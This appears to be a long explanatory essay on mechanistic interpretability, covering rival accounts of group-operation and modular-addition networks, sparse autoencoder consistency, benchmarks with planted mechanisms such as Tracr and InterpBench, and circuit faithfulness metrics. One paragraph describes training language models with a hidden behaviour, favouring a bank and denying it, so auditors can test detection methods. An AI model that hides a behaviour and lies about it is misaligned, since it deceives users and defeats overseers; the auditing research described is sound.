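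They also listed results that the representation account doesn't predict. One was the near-constant input within cosets. Another was that output weights had an average correlation of 81.4% between neurons for the same coset, but −0.2% between neurons for different subgroups of the same type, even though such neurons often belong to the same representation. Finally, when the researchers made neurons output the absolute value of negative sums instead of 0, the networks' average loss fell from about 0.000002 to almost zero.

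The intervention turned out to be poor evidence. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated it on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only cosets are single numbers and the whole group, so these networks can't use the coset algorithm. The loss still fell, from 0.071 to 0.0045, and Stander and colleagues' other interventions had effects in the same direction as before.

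Wu and colleagues' own account combines the two. In the example with three cups, if the triangle is drawn with one side horizontal, the horizontal positions of its corners relative to the centre are 1, 0 and −1 in suitable units. These are the numbers in the table, so the neuron that detects a coset also uses the representation. A shuffle moves a corner of the triangle, and the neuron receives the corner's new position along a fixed direction. For five objects, the triangle becomes five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues use the term ρ-set for a set of points that a representation only rearranges.

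Neither of the earlier observations implies this structure. A coset neuron would work just as well with inputs of 3, 2 and 1 from a and −3, −2 and −1 from b, but the representation rules these out because the corners' positions along any direction add up to 0. Conversely, a neuron whose input is the trace of a shuffle's matrix would fit the representation but not the coset account, which requires the input to be constant within each of the cosets that make up the group. One of these cosets always contains the shuffle that moves nothing and at least one other shuffle, and only the shuffle that moves nothing has a trace of 2. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have both properties exactly when they come from a ρ-set. The two accounts were therefore compatible but incomplete descriptions of single neurons, and the combined account keeps both.

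As descriptions of the whole computation, they weren't quite compatible. We can work out the logits for three cups from Wu and colleagues' formula, up to an overall scale, and compare them with the traces:

| How the candidate differs from the right answer | Trace | ρ-set circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2 | 2 |
| By a swap (three candidates) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| By a rotation (two candidates) | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

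Both rank the right answer first, and their correlation is 0.89, so a network's logits can closely resemble traces even if it never computes a trace. A difference like this may be part of the 15% of the variance that Chughtai and colleagues' traces left unexplained. Similarly, in the multiplication step, the hidden layer only adds pairs of numbers and sets negative sums to zero, yet ρ(ab) can still be read off the result. "The layer produces ρ(ab)" fairly describes the outcome, but Chughtai and colleagues left open how the neurons achieve it.

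Wu and colleagues then tried to use the accounts to prove that a network must reach a certain accuracy. Using cosets alone, they couldn't prove an accuracy above 0% for any network. Using ρ-sets, they proved nearly 100% for about half of 100 networks and 0% for most of the rest. Many of the failures had an identifiable cause, such as neurons that measured the corners along different directions. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a failed proof is only weak evidence against an account, because it may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions. All the networks they examined had both properties described by the earlier groups, so the earlier descriptions apply to more networks than the combined one does, but they give less information about each.

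The combined account also explains why five-object networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. A circuit needs a neuron for every pair of points in its ρ-set. The smallest ρ-set has 5 points for the common representation and 10 for the rare one, so their circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons respectively. Neither earlier account explains why one is learned more often.

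The dispute ended partly because a mathematical argument showed that the two patterns in the weights were compatible, and partly because closer study of the weights gave evidence of how the neurons combine, which neither group had fully specified. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites the two papers as partially correct but incomparable because of their methods. Calling them incomparable seems too pessimistic, since both groups trained the same kind of network on the same task, and Wu and colleagues compared the accounts neuron by neuron.

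### Clock and pizza

Addition modulo n works like adding hours on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 10 hours after 8 o'clock is 6 o'clock. Networks that learn this task tend to place the numbers around circles. In 2023, Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas described two ways networks get from two points on a circle to the answer, which they called the clock and the pizza. Small changes in a network's settings could determine which one it learned, and some networks used both.

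The clock algorithm adds the two angles. If x and y are the angles of the two inputs, the network can calculate the cosine of their sum from products:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

The logit of a candidate answer with angle z is then proportional to cos(x + y − z), which is highest when z = x + y. Chughtai and colleagues showed that this computation is their representation algorithm applied to the group of rotations of a circle.

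The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9, and doubling that gives 18, or 6. No multiplication of the two inputs is necessary, but the midpoint gets closer to the centre as the points move apart. Wu and colleagues give the resulting logit, which is proportional to

|cos((x − y)/2)| · cos(x + y − z)

The additional factor is 0.87 for 8 and 10, which are 60° apart, and 0.26 for 1 and 6. For 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, which gives no information about the answer. A network that uses this algorithm therefore needs several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each, so that inputs far apart on one circle are closer together on another.

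The clock and the pizza were found in different networks, so both descriptions can be true. They would be rivals if they described the same network, and we could then test which one it used by checking whether the logits shrink as the inputs move apart on a circle.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier researchers were wrong to treat such variations as different algorithms, and that all these networks implement one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By the exact theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 14. If the remainders are 2 and 3 respectively, the number belongs to both {2, 5, 8, 11, 14} and {3, 8, 13}, which are called cosets, so it must be 8.

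The integers modulo a prime such as 53 have no useful cosets, but a network can use sets that are close to cosets. For instance, cos(2π · 5x/53) is highest near 0, 11, 21, 32 and 42, which are almost evenly spaced, as the members of a coset would be. McCracken and colleagues report that neurons activate only on such "approximate cosets", and that a network narrows down the answer by combining several of them. The networks in Wu and colleagues' control experiment, which add modulo 53, therefore can't use exact cosets but may share a looser structure with the networks that Stander and colleagues studied.

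The single algorithm and the two specific ones are best understood as descriptions at different levels of detail. The factor |cos((x − y)/2)| is present in some networks and absent in others, however abstractly we describe them, and calling these two algorithms or two versions of one is mostly a choice of words. The coarser description still leads to a testable prediction. McCracken and colleagues derived from it that networks with trainable input representations or more than one hidden layer need only on the order of log n features, and report that their experiments confirmed this. With that scaling, squaring n would only double the number of features.

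Chughtai and colleagues drew a similar distinction for group multiplication. They found evidence for "weak universality", meaning networks share general principles, and against "strong universality", meaning networks share specific circuits. Over 50 training runs that differed only in random seed, networks learned different representations and different numbers of them, so someone who had explained one network in detail could not have predicted which circuits the next would contain.

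### Comparing networks without interpreting them

In all these cases, researchers had to write down an algorithm for each network before they could compare them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to skip this step. It rests on the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To find out whether networks A and B share an interpretation, a researcher would:

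1. Change parts of A that don't affect its behaviour on the task, which gives a variant that presumably has the same interpretation.
2. Measure how well a linear function can convert A's activations into the variant's and back, and do the same for A and B.
3. Record whether A is closer to its own variant or to B.
4. Repeat this many times, and with A and B in each other's roles.

If A and B share an interpretation, B should look like another variant of A, so A's own variant should be closer to A than B is in only about half of comparisons. The score, called congruity, is then 1. It falls to 0 if a network's own variant is always or never closer. For instance, if the variant is closer in 190 of 200 comparisons, the score is 0.1.

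The first test used networks with planted mechanisms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. It covered six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms. So the score also reflected how closely related two algorithms were, although nobody had designed it to.

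The second test used the Mary-and-John task. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the small and medium versions of GPT-2 and a different one in the Pythia models. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two Pythia models resembled a GPT-2 model more than expected, for unknown reasons. This test is weaker evidence than the first because the researchers used the published circuits both to decide which parts of a model they could safely change and to judge whether the scores were right.

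The method also leaves open how fine-grained an interpretation should be. If an interpretation includes every weight, no two networks are equivalent. If it includes only the inputs and outputs, all networks that solve the task are equivalent, including the clock and the pizza. The researcher chooses a point between these extremes, perhaps without noticing, by deciding which changes to a network preserve its interpretation. This choice affects the accompanying theorem, which guarantees that networks with similar activations have similar interpretations, but only to within the amount by which implementations of the same interpretation can differ. For a very abstract interpretation, that amount is so large that the guarantee hardly means anything.

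### Dictionaries of features

Disagreements about features are harder to resolve. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same activations from the same model, varying only the random seed. When SAEs with about 131,000 features each were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model, only about 30% of the features appeared in both. An older type of SAE was more consistent across seeds. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but doesn't list the features that the model really uses.

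Lin and Liu (2026) report in *Position* that Leask and colleagues inserted features from an SAE with a larger dictionary into one with a smaller dictionary, and found that about a third of the larger SAE's features were missing from the smaller. Leask and colleagues also found that features of larger SAEs could often be broken down into combinations of features from smaller ones. Lin and Liu infer that if there is no standard set of features, the set an SAE learns is arbitrary "up to rotation", and attributing a behaviour to a single feature is unjustified.

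This goes further than the evidence. The choice of dictionary is less free than Lin and Liu suggest, because most rotations would ruin its sparsity. We should also expect a larger dictionary to contain features that a smaller one had no room for. The finding that features break down into others is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes that SAEs find the smallest units, because a feature that looks basic in one dictionary is a compound in another.

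Suppose a network's inputs are red or blue squares and circles, and its activation for each is a colour vector plus a shape vector. One dictionary has the items "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", and another has "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle". Both reproduce all four activations exactly. If we change a red square's activation into a blue square's, a researcher using the first dictionary will say we replaced "red" with "blue", and one using the second will say we replaced "red square" with "blue square". They will agree on the resulting activation, and so on everything the network does next. By the test for pairs of descriptions, the two dictionaries are therefore equivalent, at least for these four inputs.

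The two researchers disagree only if one of them adds that colours and shapes are the network's *real* units. SAE training can't settle this, because it favours dictionaries in which few items are active at once. It would therefore produce the second dictionary, which needs one active item per input where the first needs two, and would probably do so with every random seed. SAEs can therefore agree without having found a network's real units, and such units may exist even when SAEs disagree. Low agreement does show that the training objective and the data don't determine the dictionary, so a researcher who has trained a single SAE can't assume that its features are the only ones that would have fitted.

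### What finer tests can settle

The group networks give realists some encouragement. Two accounts fitted much of the same evidence, and further structure in the weights supported parts of each and showed that other parts needed correcting. If explanations were only convenient summaries, we would have had little reason to expect the patterns in the two accounts to fit together neatly. A pragmatist can point out that Wu and colleagues' account covers only about half of the networks, and that the looser descriptions are more useful for learning what the networks have in common. But this objection is about which true description to use.

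The dispute about features won't end in the same way until someone says what being a unit implies. In the example, a realist might propose that a unit is whatever later layers can use separately. If intervening on the network shows that a later layer responds to colour and ignores shape, this favours the dictionary with "red" and "blue". That dictionary would also work better for a blue circle if the SAE had never seen one, because it could still describe it as "blue" plus "circle". Another researcher might call something a unit if it recurs as a whole in the data, which could favour "red square". The network and its data determine the answer under either definition, but they don't determine which definition to adopt, and the pragmatist seems to be right about that.

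## Networks built to contain a known mechanism

When nobody knows how a network works, researchers can build another network with a known mechanism and check whether their methods find it. Neuroscientists can't build a brain this way, but they can test their methods on a machine that engineers already understand.

### A computer chip as a test case

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a system with a known mechanism, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I. Engineers know how it works at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the registers that hold numbers and the unit that adds them. A team of enthusiasts had reconstructed the connections among its 3,510 transistors from photographs, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip exactly and intervene anywhere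 in it. They treated the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

They then applied standard neuroscience methods, including these:

- *Lesions.* They disabled each transistor in turn and checked which games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one, so a careless researcher might announce a "Donkey Kong transistor". In fact the transistors implement simple functions like addition, and none is specific to a game.
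- *Tuning.* The activity of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. Jonas and Kording show five examples, and none of the five is directly involved in setting the brightness.
- *Granger causality.* This method tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which stores results, but in Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
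- *Dimensionality reduction.* Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all the transistors with six signals. Some of these closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing, but this explained little about how the chip processes information.

Much of this was true of the chip, but none of it came close to the explanation that engineering students learn. Without that explanation for comparison, the results would have looked respectable.

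The lesion study resembles ablation, but interpretability researchers usually study a much narrower behaviour than starting a game. Jonas and Kording suspect that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also warn against generalising from chips to brains, which are noisier and more redundant. But they ask why methods that fail on the much simpler chip should succeed on a brain.

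### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. Their main example calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers at the four positions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. Then it averages the marks up to each position. Tracr compiles a program like this in six steps:

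1. Draw a graph of the program's operations and how they depend on each other.
2. Work out which values each variable can take. The marks, for example, can only be 0 or 1.
3. Translate each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed parts. An operation on a single position becomes an MLP, and one that combines positions becomes an attention head.
4. Assign the parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
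5. Reserve separate coordinates in the residual stream for every variable.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled model has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve of them encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. One MLP and one attention head perform all of the computation.

Unlike trained networks, Tracr models have mostly zero weights and variables that never share coordinates, so a method might succeed on them by relying on these properties. Lindner and colleagues therefore tried to compress their models by training a matrix that maps the residual stream to fewer dimensions, with all other weights fixed. The letter-counting model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

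After compression, the model of a second program, which sorts numbers, still sorted almost perfectly. But the average cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The original used a separate coordinate for each position a number could move to, while the compressed model seems to have stored the position as a single number. Although compression trained only one matrix, it made the known mechanism partly wrong as a description of the model.

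### Training a circuit into a network

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train an ordinary network to implement a chosen algorithm. They build on interchange intervention training, a method by Geiger and collaborators that runs matched interventions on the network and the algorithm during training and penalises the network when the outputs differ. But that method doesn't constrain components that don't correspond to any of the algorithm's variables.

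Suppose the algorithm is 3x + 2, and component A is meant to compute it. The network could add up three components, A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x. Its answers are right because B and C cancel. If we run it on x = 1 and swap in A's value from x = 4, the output changes from 5 to 14, just as in the algorithm. But if we swap in B's value from x = 4 instead, the output is 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, so B affects the output even though it isn't in the circuit.

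Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for this and called the result Strict Interchange Intervention Training. For a base input b and a source input s, the full objective is

L = w₁ D(N_circuit, H_variable) + w₂ D(N_outside, y) + w₃ D(N, y)

where D measures the difference between two outputs, and

- N_circuit is the network's output on b after a circuit component takes its value from s, and H_variable is the algorithm's output after the matching swap;
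- N_outside is the network's output on b after a component *outside* the circuit takes its value from s;
- N is the network's output on b with no swap, and y is the right answer for b.

The weights w₁ and w₃ were 1, and w₂ ranged from 0.4 to 10 depending on the task. In the 16 main models, Gupta and colleagues updated the network after each term separately and trained until both kinds of swap gave the required output 100% of the time on validation data. For most of the later models, they added the terms together and swapped a random half of the outside components at once. Swapping one at a time had made it possible for outside components to act as backups for each other.

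InterpBench contains 86 of these models, 85 of which implement Tracr programs for small tasks like reversing a sequence or spotting spam keywords. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from an existing collection. The last model does the Mary-and-John task with a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' circuit, in which each type of head has its own layer.

To check how realistic their models were, Gupta and colleagues trained "natural" models on the same tasks in the usual way. For the letter-counting task, they compared histograms of the weights using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence from the natural model was 0.16 for the InterpBench model and 6.87 for the Tracr model. This is weak evidence of realism, because shuffling a network's weights would destroy its mechanism but leave the histogram unchanged.

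They also ran the circuit search ACDC on each kind of model with a range of thresholds, ablated everything it rejected, and recorded the accuracy. Over five tasks, the average correlation with the natural models' accuracy was 0.80 for InterpBench models and 0.57 for Tracr models. This comparison is more relevant because it concerns how a discovery method behaves. Models trained without the strictness penalty came slightly closer to natural ones on both measures (0.12 and 0.86), but Gupta and colleagues think these differences are too small to support a conclusion. If the differences held up, dropping the penalty would make the models more realistic but leave us knowing their mechanisms less well.

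### Counting right and wrong edges

With a planted circuit, a researcher can count how many of the network's connections, or edges, a method classifies correctly. If four of a network's ten edges belong to the circuit, and a method returns five edges, three of which belong to it, then the method has classified seven edges correctly, the three it rightly included and the four it rightly left out.

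- *Precision* is the share of returned edges that are correct: 3/5 = 0.60.
- *Recall* is the share of circuit edges that the method returned: 3/4 = 0.75.
- The *F1 score* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67.

Most methods give each edge a score and leave the researcher to choose a cut-off. Say our method ranks the edges in the order right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, wrong. Different cut-offs then give different circuits:

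| Edges returned | Right | Wrong | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The false-positive rate is the share of the six edges outside the circuit that the method returned. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and AUROC is the area under that curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. Here the four circuit edges rank above 6, 6, 5 and 3 of the six other edges, so AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Ranking the edges at random would give about 0.5.

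AUROC can overstate a method's accuracy when few edges belong to the circuit. Suppose 10 of 1,000 edges are in the circuit, and a method ranks ten wrong edges first and the ten right ones next. Each right edge ranks above 980 of the 990 wrong ones, so AUROC is about 0.99, even though the method's top ten edges are all wrong.

### The ranking of discovery methods

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods by AUROC over edges on the 16 main models. ACDC tests edges by intervening on them. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that keeps or removes components, and a variant masks edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. EAP with integrated gradients averages gradients over several points to improve the estimate.

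ACDC did best overall, but its lead over EAP with integrated gradients wasn't statistically significant. It clearly beat subnetwork probing on components (p ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison on circuits found by hand hadn't shown a clear difference between the two. It beat plain EAP by even more. Its advantage over subnetwork probing on edges was significant at the 5% level but tiny. A randomly picked ACDC score would beat one from that method only about 54% of the time.

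A more serious problem is that this ranking may partly reflect how InterpBench trains its models. The gradients in these models are very small, possibly because the models were trained to 100% on both kinds of swap. Gupta and colleagues point out that this could explain why plain EAP and subnetwork probing, which rely on gradients, did poorly. If so, we have no reason to expect that part of the ranking to hold in a natural network.

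### Planted features for sparse autoencoders

InterpBench models are too small and simple to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) properly. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from predefined features instead of taking them from a network. Its standard data set has 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space, with 34 active at a time on average. Some features tend to occur together, and others form trees, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

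They trained five types of SAE with 4,096 items each and checked how well each item detects the planted feature it most resembles. The best type reached an F1 score of about 0.88. Probes trained on labelled examples averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so a linear method can detect those features from the activations. Another type, the matching pursuit SAE, reproduced the activations best but was poor at recovering features. This is a problem for judging SAEs on real models by reconstruction, which can be measured without knowing the true features.

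*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports worse results. Three types of SAE explained 67–73% of the variance in artificial activations but recovered almost none of the 3,200 planted features. A fourth type recovered nearly all of them in one of two settings. These activations had only 100 dimensions for about 20 active features, which made them far more crowded than those in SynthSAEBench and may explain some of the difference in results. Nobody knows how crowded a language model's activations are by this measure, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they can't tell which settings would be realistic.

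Planted features can also test the scores that researchers use on real models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested scores from SAEBench, the standard benchmark for SAEs, by building a perfect SAE directly from 4,096 planted features and comparing it with 35 trained ones. The spurious correlation removal score measures how well ablating SAE features corrects a biased classifier, such as one that learned about doctors only from examples of men. This score ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones. Sparse probing, which tests whether a handful of SAE features can identify a concept, tracked true quality reasonably well. Two other scores need real text or a real language model, so Chanin couldn't test them this way.

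### Sparse weights and hidden behaviours

Researchers can also make a network easier to interpret without planting a mechanism in it. In *weight-sparse transformers*, most weights are forced to zero during training, but the remaining weights are still learned. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that these models' circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with comparable training loss. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

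*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. These networks still have no ground truth to check the explanations against. A smaller circuit is easier to check thoroughly, but Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations in networks with six hidden neurons, so small size doesn't make an explanation unique.

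Researchers also train language models to have a particular hidden behaviour and then test whether an investigator can discover it. For example, they might train a model to recommend one bank whenever a user mentions a mortgage, and to deny doing so. They know the behaviour, so they can mark "it favours this bank" as correct. But training determined which heads respond to mortgages and how the model produces its denials, so the researchers don't know the mechanism. They can therefore use the model to test whether a method helps people find hidden behaviour, but not whether a proposed circuit is right. An investigator might well succeed just by asking the model about mortgages.

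### Is the planted mechanism the only correct description?

The case that a network uses only its intended mechanism is strongest with Tracr. Everything in an uncompressed model's weights comes from the program, and there was no training that could have added a second route. Each variable has its own coordinates, so researchers can set its value and observe the effect. A few interventions will show, for example, that a model compiled only to count letters doesn't keep track of vowels.

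But the program isn't the only true description of the model, and it may include variables that the model lacks. Tracr merges consecutive operations on a single position, so a program that doubles a number and then adds 1 can compile to the same weights as a program that does both in one step. The first program has a variable for the doubled number, but the network doesn't. Naively using that program as the answer key would penalize a method for correctly not finding the variable.

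InterpBench fixes less of the mechanism because its training constrains only whole heads and MLPs, so a head may do its job through where it attends, what it copies, or both. It also tests components outside the circuit only by swapping in values from other inputs. A component that always outputs 5 passes this test, since every swap replaces 5 with 5, but setting it to zero (zero ablation) could still change the answer. Gupta and colleagues found such effects in a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing symbols, where zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed the output in 75% of trials. They note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable, but they also say the result may mean their circuits are "not entirely true".

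The ground-truth circuit can also include too many components. In the model whose task is to copy its input, at least one component listed in the circuit had no measurable effect when swapped. A method that ranks that component's edges low gets a lower AUROC.

Sutter and colleagues used flexible alignment maps to fit a rival algorithm to networks trained on another one, which shows that planting a mechanism doesn't guarantee a unique description either. A planted mechanism is best seen as one correct description, at the level of detail that the designers controlled. It is grounds for rejecting a description that contradicts it at that level, but not one that is finer, coarser or in other variables. A score that counts edges nevertheless treats every difference from the planted mechanism as an error.

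### Does success carry over to natural networks?

The people who build these tests mostly claim that a method that fails on them will also fail on real models. Lindner and colleagues call evaluations on compiled models a "minimum bar rather than a full validation". Gupta and colleagues argue that methods that can't find circuits in InterpBench won't give faithful results in the largest language models, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the same argument about SAEs. Jonas and Kording reasoned the same way about the chip. The argument depends on the test network being easier than the real model in every way that matters to the method.

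Constructed networks can also be harder to interpret than real models. Very small gradients make InterpBench harder for some methods, and the activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* may be more crowded than those of real models. Researchers should check whether a failure comes from a peculiarity of the construction before they dismiss the method.

Success on InterpBench is harder to transfer to language models, because InterpBench models are tiny and each does one task, whereas a language model does many. The strictness penalty also trains away much of the redundancy that makes natural circuits difficult. In most InterpBench models, swapping a component in the circuit usually changes the output, and swapping one outside it almost never does. When Gupta and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2 small, swapping a component in Wang and colleagues' circuit changed the answer in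 2.8% of trials on average, compared with 0.9% for other components, and some of those other components had larger effects than some in the circuit. (These figures leave out the first MLP, which isn't in the published circuit and nearly always changed the answer when swapped.) A method can therefore get a perfect score on InterpBench without being tested on a circuit with such diffuse effects.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer the most direct argument for transfer to language models. Their artificial data reproduces several patterns already seen in those models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general features before specific ones, do well on quality scores despite poor reconstruction. Supervised probes also beat SAEs. These matches are encouraging, but predicting a new result would be stronger evidence. Some of the language-model results also come from SAEBench, and Chanin's audit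 recommends abandoning two of SAEBench's scores.

Spurious correlation removal, a metric in the same audit, is a better example. It did badly both on planted features and in a test that needed no ground truth, run on a real language model, Gemma 2 2B. At one setting the score fell as SAEs trained, as though an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Because the artificial and real tests are quite different, their agreement is some evidence against the metric. However, the score's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variants of the artificial data, so a researcher who had tried only the most favourable variant would have recommended the metric.

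Researchers could get stronger evidence on whether success on planted circuits transfers to natural networks by committing to a prediction in advance. They could rank discovery methods on planted circuits, predict which will do best on a natural network, and then score each method by how well its circuits predict the effects of interventions that weren't used in the search. This test doesn't require knowing the natural network's mechanism. Researchers could also make planted models more natural one step at a time, by adding size, tasks and backup pathways, and check whether the ranking holds. If the ranking changed at every step, it would be hard to trust for models more natural than the last one tested.

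*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* links the two kinds of network with "bridges", linear maps that convert activations between an existing dense model and a sparse model trained alongside it. With these maps, a mixture of layers from both models still predicts text well. A researcher could find a circuit in the sparse model, use it to predict how an intervention will change the dense model's output, and then apply the intervention to the dense model through a bridge. If the predictions held on new inputs, the circuit would provide information about a network that was not designed to be readable. This would not prove that the dense model uses the same circuit, since the mapped intervention might activate a pathway that is usually dormant.

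## What a faithfulness score shows when the true circuit is unknown

The correct edges in a natural network are unknown, so the MIB benchmark ranks discovery methods by the faithfulness of their circuits. Mueller and colleagues also included one model with a planted circuit, so readers can check whether the methods that score well on natural networks also find the correct edges in that model.

### Two areas under one curve

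So that a method's rank doesn't depend on a single cut-off, Mueller and colleagues measure the faithfulness ratio f at ten circuit sizes and compute two areas:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

C_k is the circuit the method returns when allowed to keep a share k of the edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. Since nobody can measure f at every size, Mueller and colleagues estimate these areas by joining the measured points with straight lines.

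An invented curve with five points shows how the two areas differ:

| Share of edges kept (k) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Distance from 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The strip between 0.2 and 0.5 is 0.3 wide. The average of f at its two ends is 1.15, so the strip adds 0.345 to CPR. The average distance from 1 is 0.15, so the strip adds 0.045 to CMD. All four strips together give a CPR of 1.01 and a CMD of 0.15. The larger circuits overshoot the network by about as much as the small ones fall short, and these differences largely cancel out in CPR but add up in CMD.

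Large circuits dominate both areas, because circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges cover half the range and those with under 1% cover only a hundredth of it. If f were 0 for a method's circuits with up to 1% of the edges and 1 for those with 2% or more, the method's CMD would be about 0.014, better than most scores in the benchmark. A CMD of 0.03 guarantees that f is within 0.075 of 1 for the circuit with half the edges, but f could still be 0 for the circuit with 2%. Researchers mostly want to interpret small circuits, such as the GPT-2 subgraphs that Chen and colleagues found, which have about 4% of the model's connections.

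The benchmark also needs a common unit of size, because some methods select whole heads and MLPs and others select edges. Mueller and colleagues count a node as all of its outgoing edges, and a single neuron as a proportional fraction of them. A circuit made of whole nodes therefore reaches the size limit with only a few nodes, which is probably why such circuits do badly.

### The ranking of circuit methods

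The methods differ in how they identify important edges. Exact edge patching performs an interchange intervention on each edge in turn and records the change in the output. EAP and EAP-IG estimate those changes from gradients. Uniform gradient sampling learns a mask over all the edges at once. Information flow routes keep an edge if the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's input, without any intervention.

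The table gives CMD for the three model-task pairs on which Mueller and colleagues ran every method, and the last column gives AUROC on the planted model. Lower CMD and higher AUROC are better. Interventions used values from a partner sentence unless otherwise indicated by the method's name.

| Method | GPT-2, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Planted circuit (AUROC) |
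|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
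| Node patching (estimated) | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG over inputs did best on average on both CMD and CPR, though several other methods came close. Its CMD was at most 0.04 on the indirect-object task in all four language models and 0.00 on Llama's arithmetic, but 0.22 on the harder science questions. Scoring edges at random gives a CMD of about 0.75, which is what the formula gives if f stays at 0 until a circuit has more than half the edges. So the good methods do pick out edges that matter a lot under this kind of intervention.

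CPR can be far above 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports private test set results in which EAP-IG over inputs has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. These scores can't describe the same circuits. CMD counts every deviation and CPR lets some of them cancel, so a CMD of 0.03 would limit CPR to between 0.97 and 1.03. The same edge scores must have produced two sets of circuits, presumably by keeping the most helpful edges for CPR and the most influential edges, helpful or harmful, for CMD. The CPR circuits give the right answer far more strongly than GPT-2 does, so they are a poor guide to how GPT-2 arrives at its usual answer.

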